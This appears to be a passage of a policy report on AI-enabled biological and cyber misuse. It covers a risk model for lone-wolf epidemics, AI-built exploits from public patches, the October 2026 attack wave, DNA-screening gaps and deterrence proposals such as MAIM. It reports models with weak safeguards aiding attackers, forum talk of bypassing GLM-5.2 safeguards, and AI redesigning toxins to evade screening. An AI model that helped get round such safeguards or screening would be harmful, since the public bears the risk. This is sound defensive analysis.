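Rodriguez and colleagues reanalyzed one task in which participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting the physical work. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly. But their laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of these 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would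 have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more able to begin with.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about current models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites work showing that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A novice may still be unable to follow accurate guidance, and only another laboratory trial can show how many would succeed. Reflection says it has begun such trials for more capable models.

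Researchers also disagree about how much of an obstacle tacit knowledge is. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people can learn basic laboratory techniques within weeks. Working out why an unfamiliar experiment failed takes years of experience, but they think the simplest forms of misuse would not require that skill. The 2025 trial partly supports them. Over half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected, but very few participants completed the whole sequence.

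Anthropic said in its September 2026 misuse report that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user do dangerous biological research. The company said the evidence for its current models is "no longer certain", as WDBO reported. Trials of novices provide little evidence about how much AI helps skilled users.

### From test results to yearly risk

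None of these studies shows how likely an attack is. Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, built a model to connect their findings to that likelihood. It estimates the yearly chance that a "lone wolf", meaning one person or a group of up to five, deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The model excludes states and larger groups such as Aum.

The model is a more detailed version of the general formula for risk from many holders. It multiplies six numbers, with separate values for biologists with laboratory doctorates, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates"), and everyone else.

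- A is the number of people who have the relevant education and could afford the equipment, which costs at least $10,000. Righetti scaled up American figures to estimate the number worldwide.
- L is the share who could make a virus as complex as influenza in a working laboratory if nobody tried to stop them. Experts disagree strongly about this number. It depends partly on persistence, and Righetti assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles.
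- O is the share of those people who would also succeed outside a controlled laboratory, where they must obtain materials, avoid the police and release the virus. Righetti's summary tables label it as the share "caught or stopped", but the text defines it as the share that gets through. The totals fit the text's definition.
- R is the chance that a person sets out to cause an epidemic in a given year.
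- E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. Righetti puts it at 20%, relying heavily on private conversations with experts, and leaves out some details because they are sensitive.
- D is the number of deaths if an epidemic occurs. The central value is 2.5 million, based on natural epidemics.

The evidence for R is especially indirect. Righetti reviewed past plots and judged that about two science graduates in 30 years might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Dividing by the roughly 20 million such graduates worldwide gives about 0.003 per million per year, but Righetti used a smaller population and got 0.01. Attempts to assassinate American presidents give a higher rate, about 0.1 per million. Righetti settled on 0.03 for science graduates and ten times that for biologists, who are more aware of the possibility and more likely to succeed.

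The model then estimates what would happen if AI passed two thresholds. The first is met if a randomised trial shows that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make such a virus within three months. The second is met if AI helps them write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9. In RAND's work, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

Righetti assumes that AI this capable would also double the biologists' laboratory success rate. More people would try if they expected to succeed, so R doubles for the other two groups. O stays the same, because AI would improve people's plans but the newly capable attackers would be less able on average. The table shows the central values before and after AI passes the thresholds. The last three rows come from multiplying these values.

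| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share that gets through (O) | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Yearly attempts per million people (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| People able to carry out an attack | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
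| Expected releases per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.001 → 0.010 |
| Share of total risk | 74% → 21% | 20% → 61% | 7% → 18% |

Today, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk, although they make up less than a thousandth of the people in the model. With AI help, science graduates account for most of it. The risk from biologists doubles, but the risk from science graduates rises 22-fold, because 11 times as many can succeed and each is twice as likely to try. Background checks on laboratory staff would therefore cover a much smaller share of the total risk than they do now.

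Adding the expected releases and multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives a yearly risk of about 0.16% today and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's own figures, 0.15% and about 1.0%, differ slightly because they come from simulations that draw each number from a range. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 1.0% adds up to about 10%, compared with 1.5% at today's rate.

Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are the middle results of the simulations; multiplying the central values instead gives roughly twice as many deaths. If AI could also help people identify more dangerous viruses, Righetti estimates expected deaths would reach about 52,000 a year.

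Skill and intent have a much larger effect together than separately. If 10% of science graduates could make a virus but no more of them wanted to, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one in a million wanted to but AI gave them no help, the figure would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000.

### How far to trust these numbers

The ranges are very wide. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% today, and from 0.15% to nearly 13% with AI. The interval for expected deaths with AI runs from about 1,200 to 305,000. The bottom of the range with AI equals the central estimate without it.

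Six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read Righetti's draft first, which may have pulled their estimates towards those in the draft, so their agreement is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be.

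The estimate with AI applies only once models pass both thresholds. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that models from mid-2025 had not passed the laboratory threshold. The completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. A gain of 10 points was therefore unlikely, even on tasks simpler than making an influenza virus. Nobody has published a comparable trial of current models.

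Broader expert surveys produce higher numbers because they cover more kinds of harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's reasons and could change their answers. They judged the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks to be among the five most severe risks, and gave it a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions.

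This is compatible with Righetti's estimate, which comes to about 5% over five years with AI. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, and they also included cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and attacks by states. A costly cyberattack that killed nobody could meet their definition. The experts also gave each of the 24 risks, including environmental harm and inequality, more than a 5% chance of catastrophe despite precautions. That may mean they were generally alarmed or found the lower end of the scale hard to use. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

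The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), by Stephen Casper and others, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a first major attack using cyber, biological or chemical means. It describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine predictions about how the first real one may happen, worded so that the attack could prove them wrong. Righetti's estimate of yearly risk is harder to test, because one epidemic, or several decades without one, would do little to show whether it should have been 0.1% or 1%.

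### What divides the sceptics from the worried

Further trials can narrow the disagreement between sceptics and worried researchers about laboratory skill, but they are much less likely to settle how many people would attempt a catastrophe (Righetti's R). The plausible range for R among biologists and science graduates spans a factor of 100, whereas passing both AI thresholds raises the total risk only about sevenfold. If R were ten times lower than Righetti's central values for every group, the yearly risk with AI would be about 0.1%, which is below the central estimate for today. If R were ten times higher, the risk would be about 11%.

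CSIS gives two reasons to expect few attempts. Terrorists avoid biological weapons partly because the weapons are difficult and unreliable, and better AI would weaken that reason. Most terrorist organisations have also shown little interest in biological mass killing, and making it easier would not necessarily change that. The worried researchers put more weight on the first reason, and on the few people who do want to kill this way, such as the disturbed person who Amodei fears could gain an expert's skill.

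Public records can't show how many such people there are, because most of them have never had a realistic way to act. Righetti suggests that government agencies may be able to narrow the range, since they know about plots that the public never hears of.

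## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

People who want to cause a catastrophe may still fail if AI strengthens defences faster than it strengthens attacks. In cybersecurity, 2026 provided a rough test of this. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview in April. About five months later, Z.ai published a model almost as good at building exploits, and security firms have since reported what happened to their clients. There has been no such test in biology, but experience with COVID-19 gives some idea of how quickly defenders could respond.

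### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Project Glasswing began in April with twelve large technology partners, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. By late May about 50 organisations were taking part, and Anthropic later added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Most of the early partners build or maintain software that other organisations depend on, so one repair can protect many users.

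Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about a month. Several partners were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If Holley is right, Firefox could reach the point in Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory where further progress on both sides favours the defender.

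Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results by 22 May:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security researchers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
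| Reported to maintainers, some without a check | 530 |
| Known to be fixed | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies did better with their own code, which they could change without waiting for a volunteer. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

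The count of 75 probably understates what Glasswing achieved. Maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some also fix flaws without announcing it. But outsiders have had trouble following progress since then. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months and reported many discrepancies, partly because Anthropic had updated it only twice. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says it withholds the details because they would endanger users who have not yet updated their software.

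Anthropic says progress now depends less on finding flaws than on how quickly people can check, report and fix them. It therefore plans to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches.

### The patch gap

A fix protects users only once they install it. The patch gap is the time between programmers writing a fix and users receiving it. During this time, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. This comparison used to take scarce experts days or weeks. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware struck 59 days after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

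In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much AI shortens that work. They used 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The fixes were published a median of 19 days before the releases that contained them. Given only the fixes and the software, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

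For any one fix, we can write

days exposed = patch gap − days needed to build an exploit,

or zero if the result is negative. When an exploit took a month, a 19-day gap was short enough. When it takes half a day, the same gap leaves users exposed for 18 and a half days. Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly updates. If that cut the gap to seven days, users would still be exposed for six and a half.

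Firefox is an easy case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically. Xiao and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on 21 fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret. The model built eight complete exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to an attack, but the model could trigger 13 of those 14. Organisations use such ratings to help decide what to patch first, so they may now be leaving some dangerous flaws until last.

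The study overstates the danger in some respects. The Firefox tests used only the JavaScript component, and an attack on the complete browser must get past further protections. An attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, many organisations take weeks or months to install patches, and the makers of medical devices and industrial equipment may take longer.

### GLM-5.3 and Lambert's prediction

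After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Fasano and colleagues judged that its weak safeguards had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, although defenders could use it too. Lambert disagreed about how much this would matter, writing more than a month after the release that there was little public evidence of change. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had called the prospect of criminals obtaining Mythos "an actual disaster". Responding to such warnings, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing problem and not a sudden jump.

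A few weeks later, there was a wave of critical disclosures and intrusions that the industry calls Black October. It centred on two flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. An attacker could exploit them to take over the computer hosting a site. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the company spent two months coordinating the response with PHP's maintainers and several security firms.

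The maintainers planned to release the repair on 21 October, but it became public more than six hours early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, relays a report from Amazon that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since 17 October. Some websites shut down until they could update. The Internet Archive went offline after attacks began. It used Anthropic's Claude to adapt the repair to its older versions of PHP, ran simulated attacks with models on its own computers, and was back online within a day.

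### What October's attacks owe to open models

The PHP flaws do not support the claim that open-weight models caused the crisis. The security company Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, found both independently. A third team rediscovered the problem in one night by simply asking a frontier model to look for bad flaws in PHP. The problem was so easy to find that secrecy could not have protected websites for long.

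The clearest evidence that GLM-5.3 could help attackers comes from an experiment at Epoch AI, a research institute. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model compromised all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the quickest took 12 hours. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, Epoch's researchers attacked the complete browser, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

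The experiment also shows that attackers still face limits. The researchers spent over $100,000 on Firefox, mostly on preparation, and a similar amount on Google's Chrome without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions depended on an additional, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after the researchers reported it, which should make later attacks harder. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

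Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security firms, published at the end of November. Some of the firms gave figures for October:

| Firm | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Three times as many attacks as a year earlier |
| GuidePoint Security | Fivefold jump in emergency requests from regular clients |
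| Cisco | More than double its monthly average for 2026 |
| Kroll | Up 72% on a year earlier |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but severe breaches steady |
| Sophos and Huntress | No overall change on a year earlier |

Something clearly changed for several of these firms, but the figures do not show why. Closed models were improving at the same time, and the PHP disclosure gave every attacker the same new target. Ransomware groups had also returned from their usual summer lull, which could inflate Cisco's comparison with its monthly average, though not the comparisons with October 2025. Calls for help also increase when people are more worried, not only when there are more break-ins. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) describes one team that spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work.

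Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #84*, link the October incidents to AI in general. Neither The News International nor Sabin names an open-weight model behind any attack. This is only weak evidence that open-weight models weren't used, because a criminal who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. Criminals were interested in these models. In June, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos predicted in April that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, and that ransomware groups could then work "without leaving traces".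 The October incidents fit that forecast, but they would also fit a surge that came mostly from closed models.

On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his prediction but said he was nervous about it, and he doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive change forced on the whole software industry. He took the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system was working, but the responders were less cheerful. One told Sabin that an investigation that used to need one consultant now takes between five and 20 people, and some expect the battle to last 12 to 18 months.

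So far Lambert's narrower claim looks better than his broader one. Serious disruption began within weeks after he said that little had changed, but it mostly affected organisations that run large digital services, and public infrastructure kept working. The survey's figures stop at October, so they don't show whether the surge continued through November or faded once website owners had updated PHP.

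### Why defence is slower in biology

A software company can write one patch and send it to millions of machines overnight. Vaccinating people is harder because a factory has to make each dose, a clinic has to store it and a nurse has to give it, and each person can refuse it.

COVID-19 vaccines took far longer to test, manufacture and distribute than to design. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within about two days. Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine that December, almost 11 months later, and testing and manufacturing took nearly all of that time. AI can help most with design, which was already fast, and much less with trials, where researchers must wait to see whether volunteers fall ill. Distribution took longer still, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people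 in low-income countries had received a dose.

Governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI have set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be a great improvement, but omicron infected a quarter of Americans in 100 days. Some diseases also resist vaccines altogether, such as HIV, for which researchers have sought a vaccine for four decades without success.

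Early detection can leave defenders with fewer cases to contain. If cases of a new disease double every five days, a warning that arrives 30 days earlier comes six doublings sooner, when there are one sixty-fourth as many cases to trace and isolate. Laboratories can already look for known viruses in sewage. To catch an unfamiliar one, they have to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and recognise that something in it is dangerous. This costs more, and few places do it routinely. An attacker who released a pathogen in several cities at once would shorten whatever warning defenders gained.

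### Protection that does not depend on the pathogen

Masks and air cleaning can protect people even when nobody knows which virus is spreading, so governments can prepare them in advance. A well-fitted N95 respirator filters at least 95% of very small airborne particles. Reusable rubber respirators filter at least as well, and a worker can wear the same one for months, which makes them suitable for stockpiles. Filters can remove viruses from indoor air, and ultraviolet lamps can inactivate them.

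These measures can shrink an outbreak without preventing every infection. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air prevents 40% of those infections and masks prevent half of the rest, each case leads to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. Defenders lack this advantage in cybersecurity, where a skilled attacker can search for the one unprotected machine. But the same measures would not stop a virus as contagious as measles, because one case can infect 12 or more people in a population without immunity, and the measures would reduce 12 new cases only to 3.6.

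The main obstacle to these defenses is the time it takes to put them in place. Ventilation systems last for decades, and owners have little reason to pay for a benefit that mostly goes to other people. A country that started today would need years to protect most of its buildings. Factories cannot make billions of respirators in the first weeks of a pandemic, as hospitals learned in 2020. A limited stockpile would go first to the people who keep food, water, power and hospitals running, because their absence could turn a severe pandemic into a collapse.

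### Screening DNA orders

Other measures aim to stop an attacker before an outbreak. Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialist companies. When a company screens an order, software compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it matches one, an employee checks the customer's identity and what they want the DNA for. An attacker with excellent advice from an AI model would still have to pass this check unless they could get the material another way.

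Much of the industry screens voluntarily, but at the start of 2026 no general law in the United States, Britain or the European Union required every company to do so. The American rules applied through research funding. A 2024 framework required federally funded scientists to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory if the European Parliament and member states adopt it.

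When screening is voluntary, a buyer can go to whichever company checks least. Even companies that screen can miss dangerous orders. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. The pieces were harmless as sent, but the suppliers should have noticed them. A company also cannot see what its customers buy from other companies, and a laboratory with its own DNA synthesiser may not need a supplier. Screening also does not affect someone who already has a sample of the pathogen.

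AI creates a further gap, because screening software that looks for known sequences may not recognise a new one that does the same thing. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxic proteins so that screening programs often missed them. The team and the programs' makers then developed a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. This is one of the few cases in biology where defenders could respond as they do in cybersecurity, by updating software for many users at once.

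### When wider access helps the defender

Saxe argues that the effect of a new cyber capability depends on who adopts it, how, and how fast. The events of 2026 support this and suggest that wider access is likely to favour defenders under three conditions: they can repair a weakness quickly, someone can distribute the repair centrally, and an attacker needs many steps to succeed.

An attack that takes many steps helps defenders because they can stop it at any step. AISI's 32-step simulated attack had no defenders, but if a real network had a 10% chance of detecting the intruder at each step, the attack would go unnoticed only about 3% of the time. This advantage shrinks as models become more reliable. Without defenders, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes 3% of 32-step attacks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes 72%.

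| Target | Quick repair | Central distribution | Many steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers and cloud services | Usually days | Yes | Usually |
| Websites built on shared code | Days once someone finds the flaw | Partly: each operator must update | Sometimes very few |
| Power grids and hospitals | Often months or longer | Rarely | Yes, especially to disable many at once |
| People exposed to a contagious pathogen | Months at best | No | Many before release, none afterwards |

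Browsers and cloud services meet the conditions best, but a flaw in one of them would rarely cause a global catastrophe by itself, whereas an attack that disabled power and water in many countries could. Old equipment and slow maintenance make utilities easier to attack, but an attacker would have to breach many separate systems. Wider access to AI may help defenders in the long run if utilities use it to find and fix their own weaknesses, but those with the fewest staff will probably be the last to do so. A break in widely used encryption would be worse for defenders than an ordinary software flaw, because organisations would need years to replace the encryption.

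An engineered pandemic fits the conditions least well. Defenders have many chances to stop the attacker beforehand, through DNA screening, checks on equipment and ordinary police work. Once the pathogen is spreading, its maker does not have to do anything more, and any defence not prepared in advance arrives late. Giving more people the same biological AI model would speed up some vaccine research, but people would still have to build factories and install filters.

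The argument that publishing a model helps cyber defenders therefore does not apply to its biological abilities. But a general-purpose model has both cyber and biological abilities, and its developer can publish the former alone only by keeping dangerous biology out of the training data.

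## Whether deterrence works on hostile states and small groups

Even where defences are weak, an attacker may hold back for fear of the consequences. Nuclear-armed states have relied on that fear for decades. But some small actors have little to lose, and AI may make it harder to tell who was behind an attack.

### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the action less attractive. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would leave the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeded. Deterrence by denial makes success so unlikely that an attack isn't worth attempting. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives economic sanctions as an example of punishment and arming an ally as an example of denial.

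The threat of punishment works only if the victim can identify the attacker and reach something the attacker values. The attacker must also believe that the victim will carry out the threat, and that holding back will avoid the punishment. A group that expects to be destroyed whatever it does has no reason to hold back.

We can put these conditions into a simple inequality. Let s be the chance that an attack succeeds, V the value the attacker places on success, k the effort an attempt takes, and C the loss that punishment would cause. Let q be the chance of punishment after an attack and r the chance of suffering the same punishment without one. A calculating attacker holds back if

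s × V < (q − r) × C + k.

Suppose an attacker values success at 100, has a 10% chance of achieving it, and would lose 50 if punished. Ignoring effort, the expected gain from attacking is 10. If the chance of punishment is 50% after an attack and 10% otherwise, attacking adds 20 to the expected loss from punishment, so the attacker holds back. If AI makes attackers harder to trace and the chance of punishment after an attack falls to 25%, attacking adds only 7.5, and the attack goes ahead. For someone who doesn't mind dying, the loss from punishment may be close to zero, which would leave only denial, meaning making the attack less likely to succeed.

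### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a standoff between superpowers, mainly the United States and China, that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They fear that one state will build superintelligence first and either dominate all the others or lose control of it. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it is finished. If every state knows this, the threat of sabotage should deter them all from racing for dominance.

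An escalation ladder of sabotage would start with spying and covert interference in training runs, followed by open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human researchers. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such projects are easy to disrupt at present because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and most developers have weak security.

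Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD a state retaliates after an attack, but MAIM has it sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anyone. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of preemption, but they see an advantage in this, because the owner of a sabotaged project loses the work even if nobody can identify the saboteur. MAIM therefore works mainly by denying a rival the results of its project, rather than by threatening punishment.

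### Four disputes about MAIM

**Red lines.** AI improves in small steps, with nothing as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state could say which step justifies an attack. MIRI adds that a red line at intelligence recursion may be too late, because the final stage could go too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put that stage at months to years, and that deterrence doesn't require exact thresholds. American generals have suggested that a cyberattack could bring a nuclear response if it were destructive enough, without specifying a threshold, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. That example supports being vague about the response more than being vague about the trigger, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a rival could automate its research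 gradually without any single event to respond to.

**Visibility.** Governments can count chips and photograph data centres, but both are imperfect signs of AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior US officials in January 2025 partly because better algorithms had reduced the hardware it needed. GLM-5.3 is a newer example, since its large gains in hacking came from further training of an existing base model.

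False alarms could be common. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival has started a dangerous project, and that spies notice 90% of real projects but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. About 27% of alarms would be real. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states respond to early signs with mild measures and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies.

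Developers could spread training across many sites or move it after an attack. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cutting the power may not work either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

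A cyberattack might only delay an AI project. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11% of a project's chips, a ten-month training run would take a little over 11 months. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other and slowed progress without stopping it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists whether repeated sabotage is viable as an open question.

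In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM suggests that rivals could agree to keep their computing centralised and therefore vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a state that had to protect itself would have less to spend on research and would reveal its intentions.

**Escalation.** Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might therefore prefer to risk American dominance rather than launch such an attack. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps and regular communication would reduce it. Their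 reply is convincing about the motive for sabotage, but governments that prepare for sabotage and announce it as policy may become more willing to carry it out.

Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own systems and societies more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making the US AI industry harder to disable. Both proposals use denial to protect AI projects from attack, whereas MAIM uses it to stop those projects.

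### What MAIM does about small actors

A cult or lone attacker with a downloaded model has no large data centre to sabotage and isn't trying to dominate other states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore rely on MAIM only for deterrence among rational states, and propose nonproliferation against terrorists.

MAIM could still help indirectly. If it stopped a state from building a more dangerous model, nobody could steal or publish that model. It could also make governments more willing to accept inspections that would reveal poor security. But the commenter defending MAIM counts stealing a rival's weights as a form of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would also create another copy that someone could leak, so this tactic could increase the number of actors who hold the model.

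Mazarr expects few deliberate misuses of AI to come from great powers and fears that separate threats from individuals and groups will accumulate. If he is right, even a successful MAIM regime would not deter most attempted misuse.

### Hostile states

States are the easiest actors to deter, because they have the most to lose. The risk that a contagious pathogen could spread back to the country that released it also deters them. But a state deterred from using a weapon may still develop one. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

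A state can also hide its role by using a proxy. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the internet domains of two tools used by a Chinese hacking group that the FBI calls QTFY. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the group worked for a private company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group had operated since 2018, and its targets included NASA and the US Senate. Investigators traced the connection only after eight years, and the seizure did the Chinese government little harm.

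Governments tolerate some espionage partly because severe retaliation would be disproportionate. A state planning an attack that would kill millions could not expect the same restraint. A government that expects to fall anyway is a more serious worry, because the threat of destruction would no longer deter it.

### Groups that others can reach

Some groups hold territory or depend on a sponsor, and a potential victim can threaten either one. Libya is the strongest example of pressure on a sponsor working. After investigators linked its agents to the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland, years of sanctions led it to hand over two suspects. In 2003 it accepted responsibility and agreed to pay compensation. Afghanistan's Taliban government, by contrast, sheltered al-Qaeda despite American warnings and lost power after the attacks of September 2001. The warnings failed to prevent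 those attacks, though the Taliban's fall may have made other governments more careful.

Threatening a group's territory can deter it only if the group can keep that territory by holding back. The Islamic State ruled parts of Iraq and Syria, but an international coalition was already trying to destroy it. In the inequality, r was almost as high as q, so a threat of further punishment added little deterrence.

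Aum Shinrikyo shows how the threat of punishment can make an attack more likely. The cult had property, money and a leader the police could arrest. When it released sarin in 1995, it expected police raids and apparently hoped to disrupt them. A group that believes the world is about to end may also see retaliation as confirmation of its beliefs.

### Lone attackers

Lone attackers differ in how much they fear prison. That fear may be one reason so few skilled biologists have attacked anyone, but it matters much less to someone who plans to die. In Righetti's model, AI help moves most of the risk from biologists with doctorates to a much larger group of science graduates. If would-be attackers in this group have less to lose on average than those with doctorates, the threat of prison will deter a smaller share of them.

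Denial can still work on people who don't fear punishment. DNA screening and checks on laboratory equipment raise k, the effort an attempt takes, so some people will give up. Others value mass death so highly that an attempt seems worthwhile even with a 1% chance of success. Denial won't persuade them to stop, but it can make their attempts fail.

### Holding suppliers responsible

Strategists faced a similar problem with nuclear terrorism. They doubted that threats would deter a terrorist who wanted to use a bomb, so they tried to deter the states that could supply one. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, President George W. Bush said the United States would hold North Korea fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to anyone.

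In 2013, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press examined whether a state could give terrorists a nuclear bomb and escape blame. They found that investigators had identified the attackers in 36 of 37 attacks that killed at least ten people in the United States or the territory of a major ally. Few terrorist groups have state sponsors, and those that do usually have only one or two, so identifying the group would often identify the supplier. Lieber and Press concluded that a state could not expect to remain anonymous.

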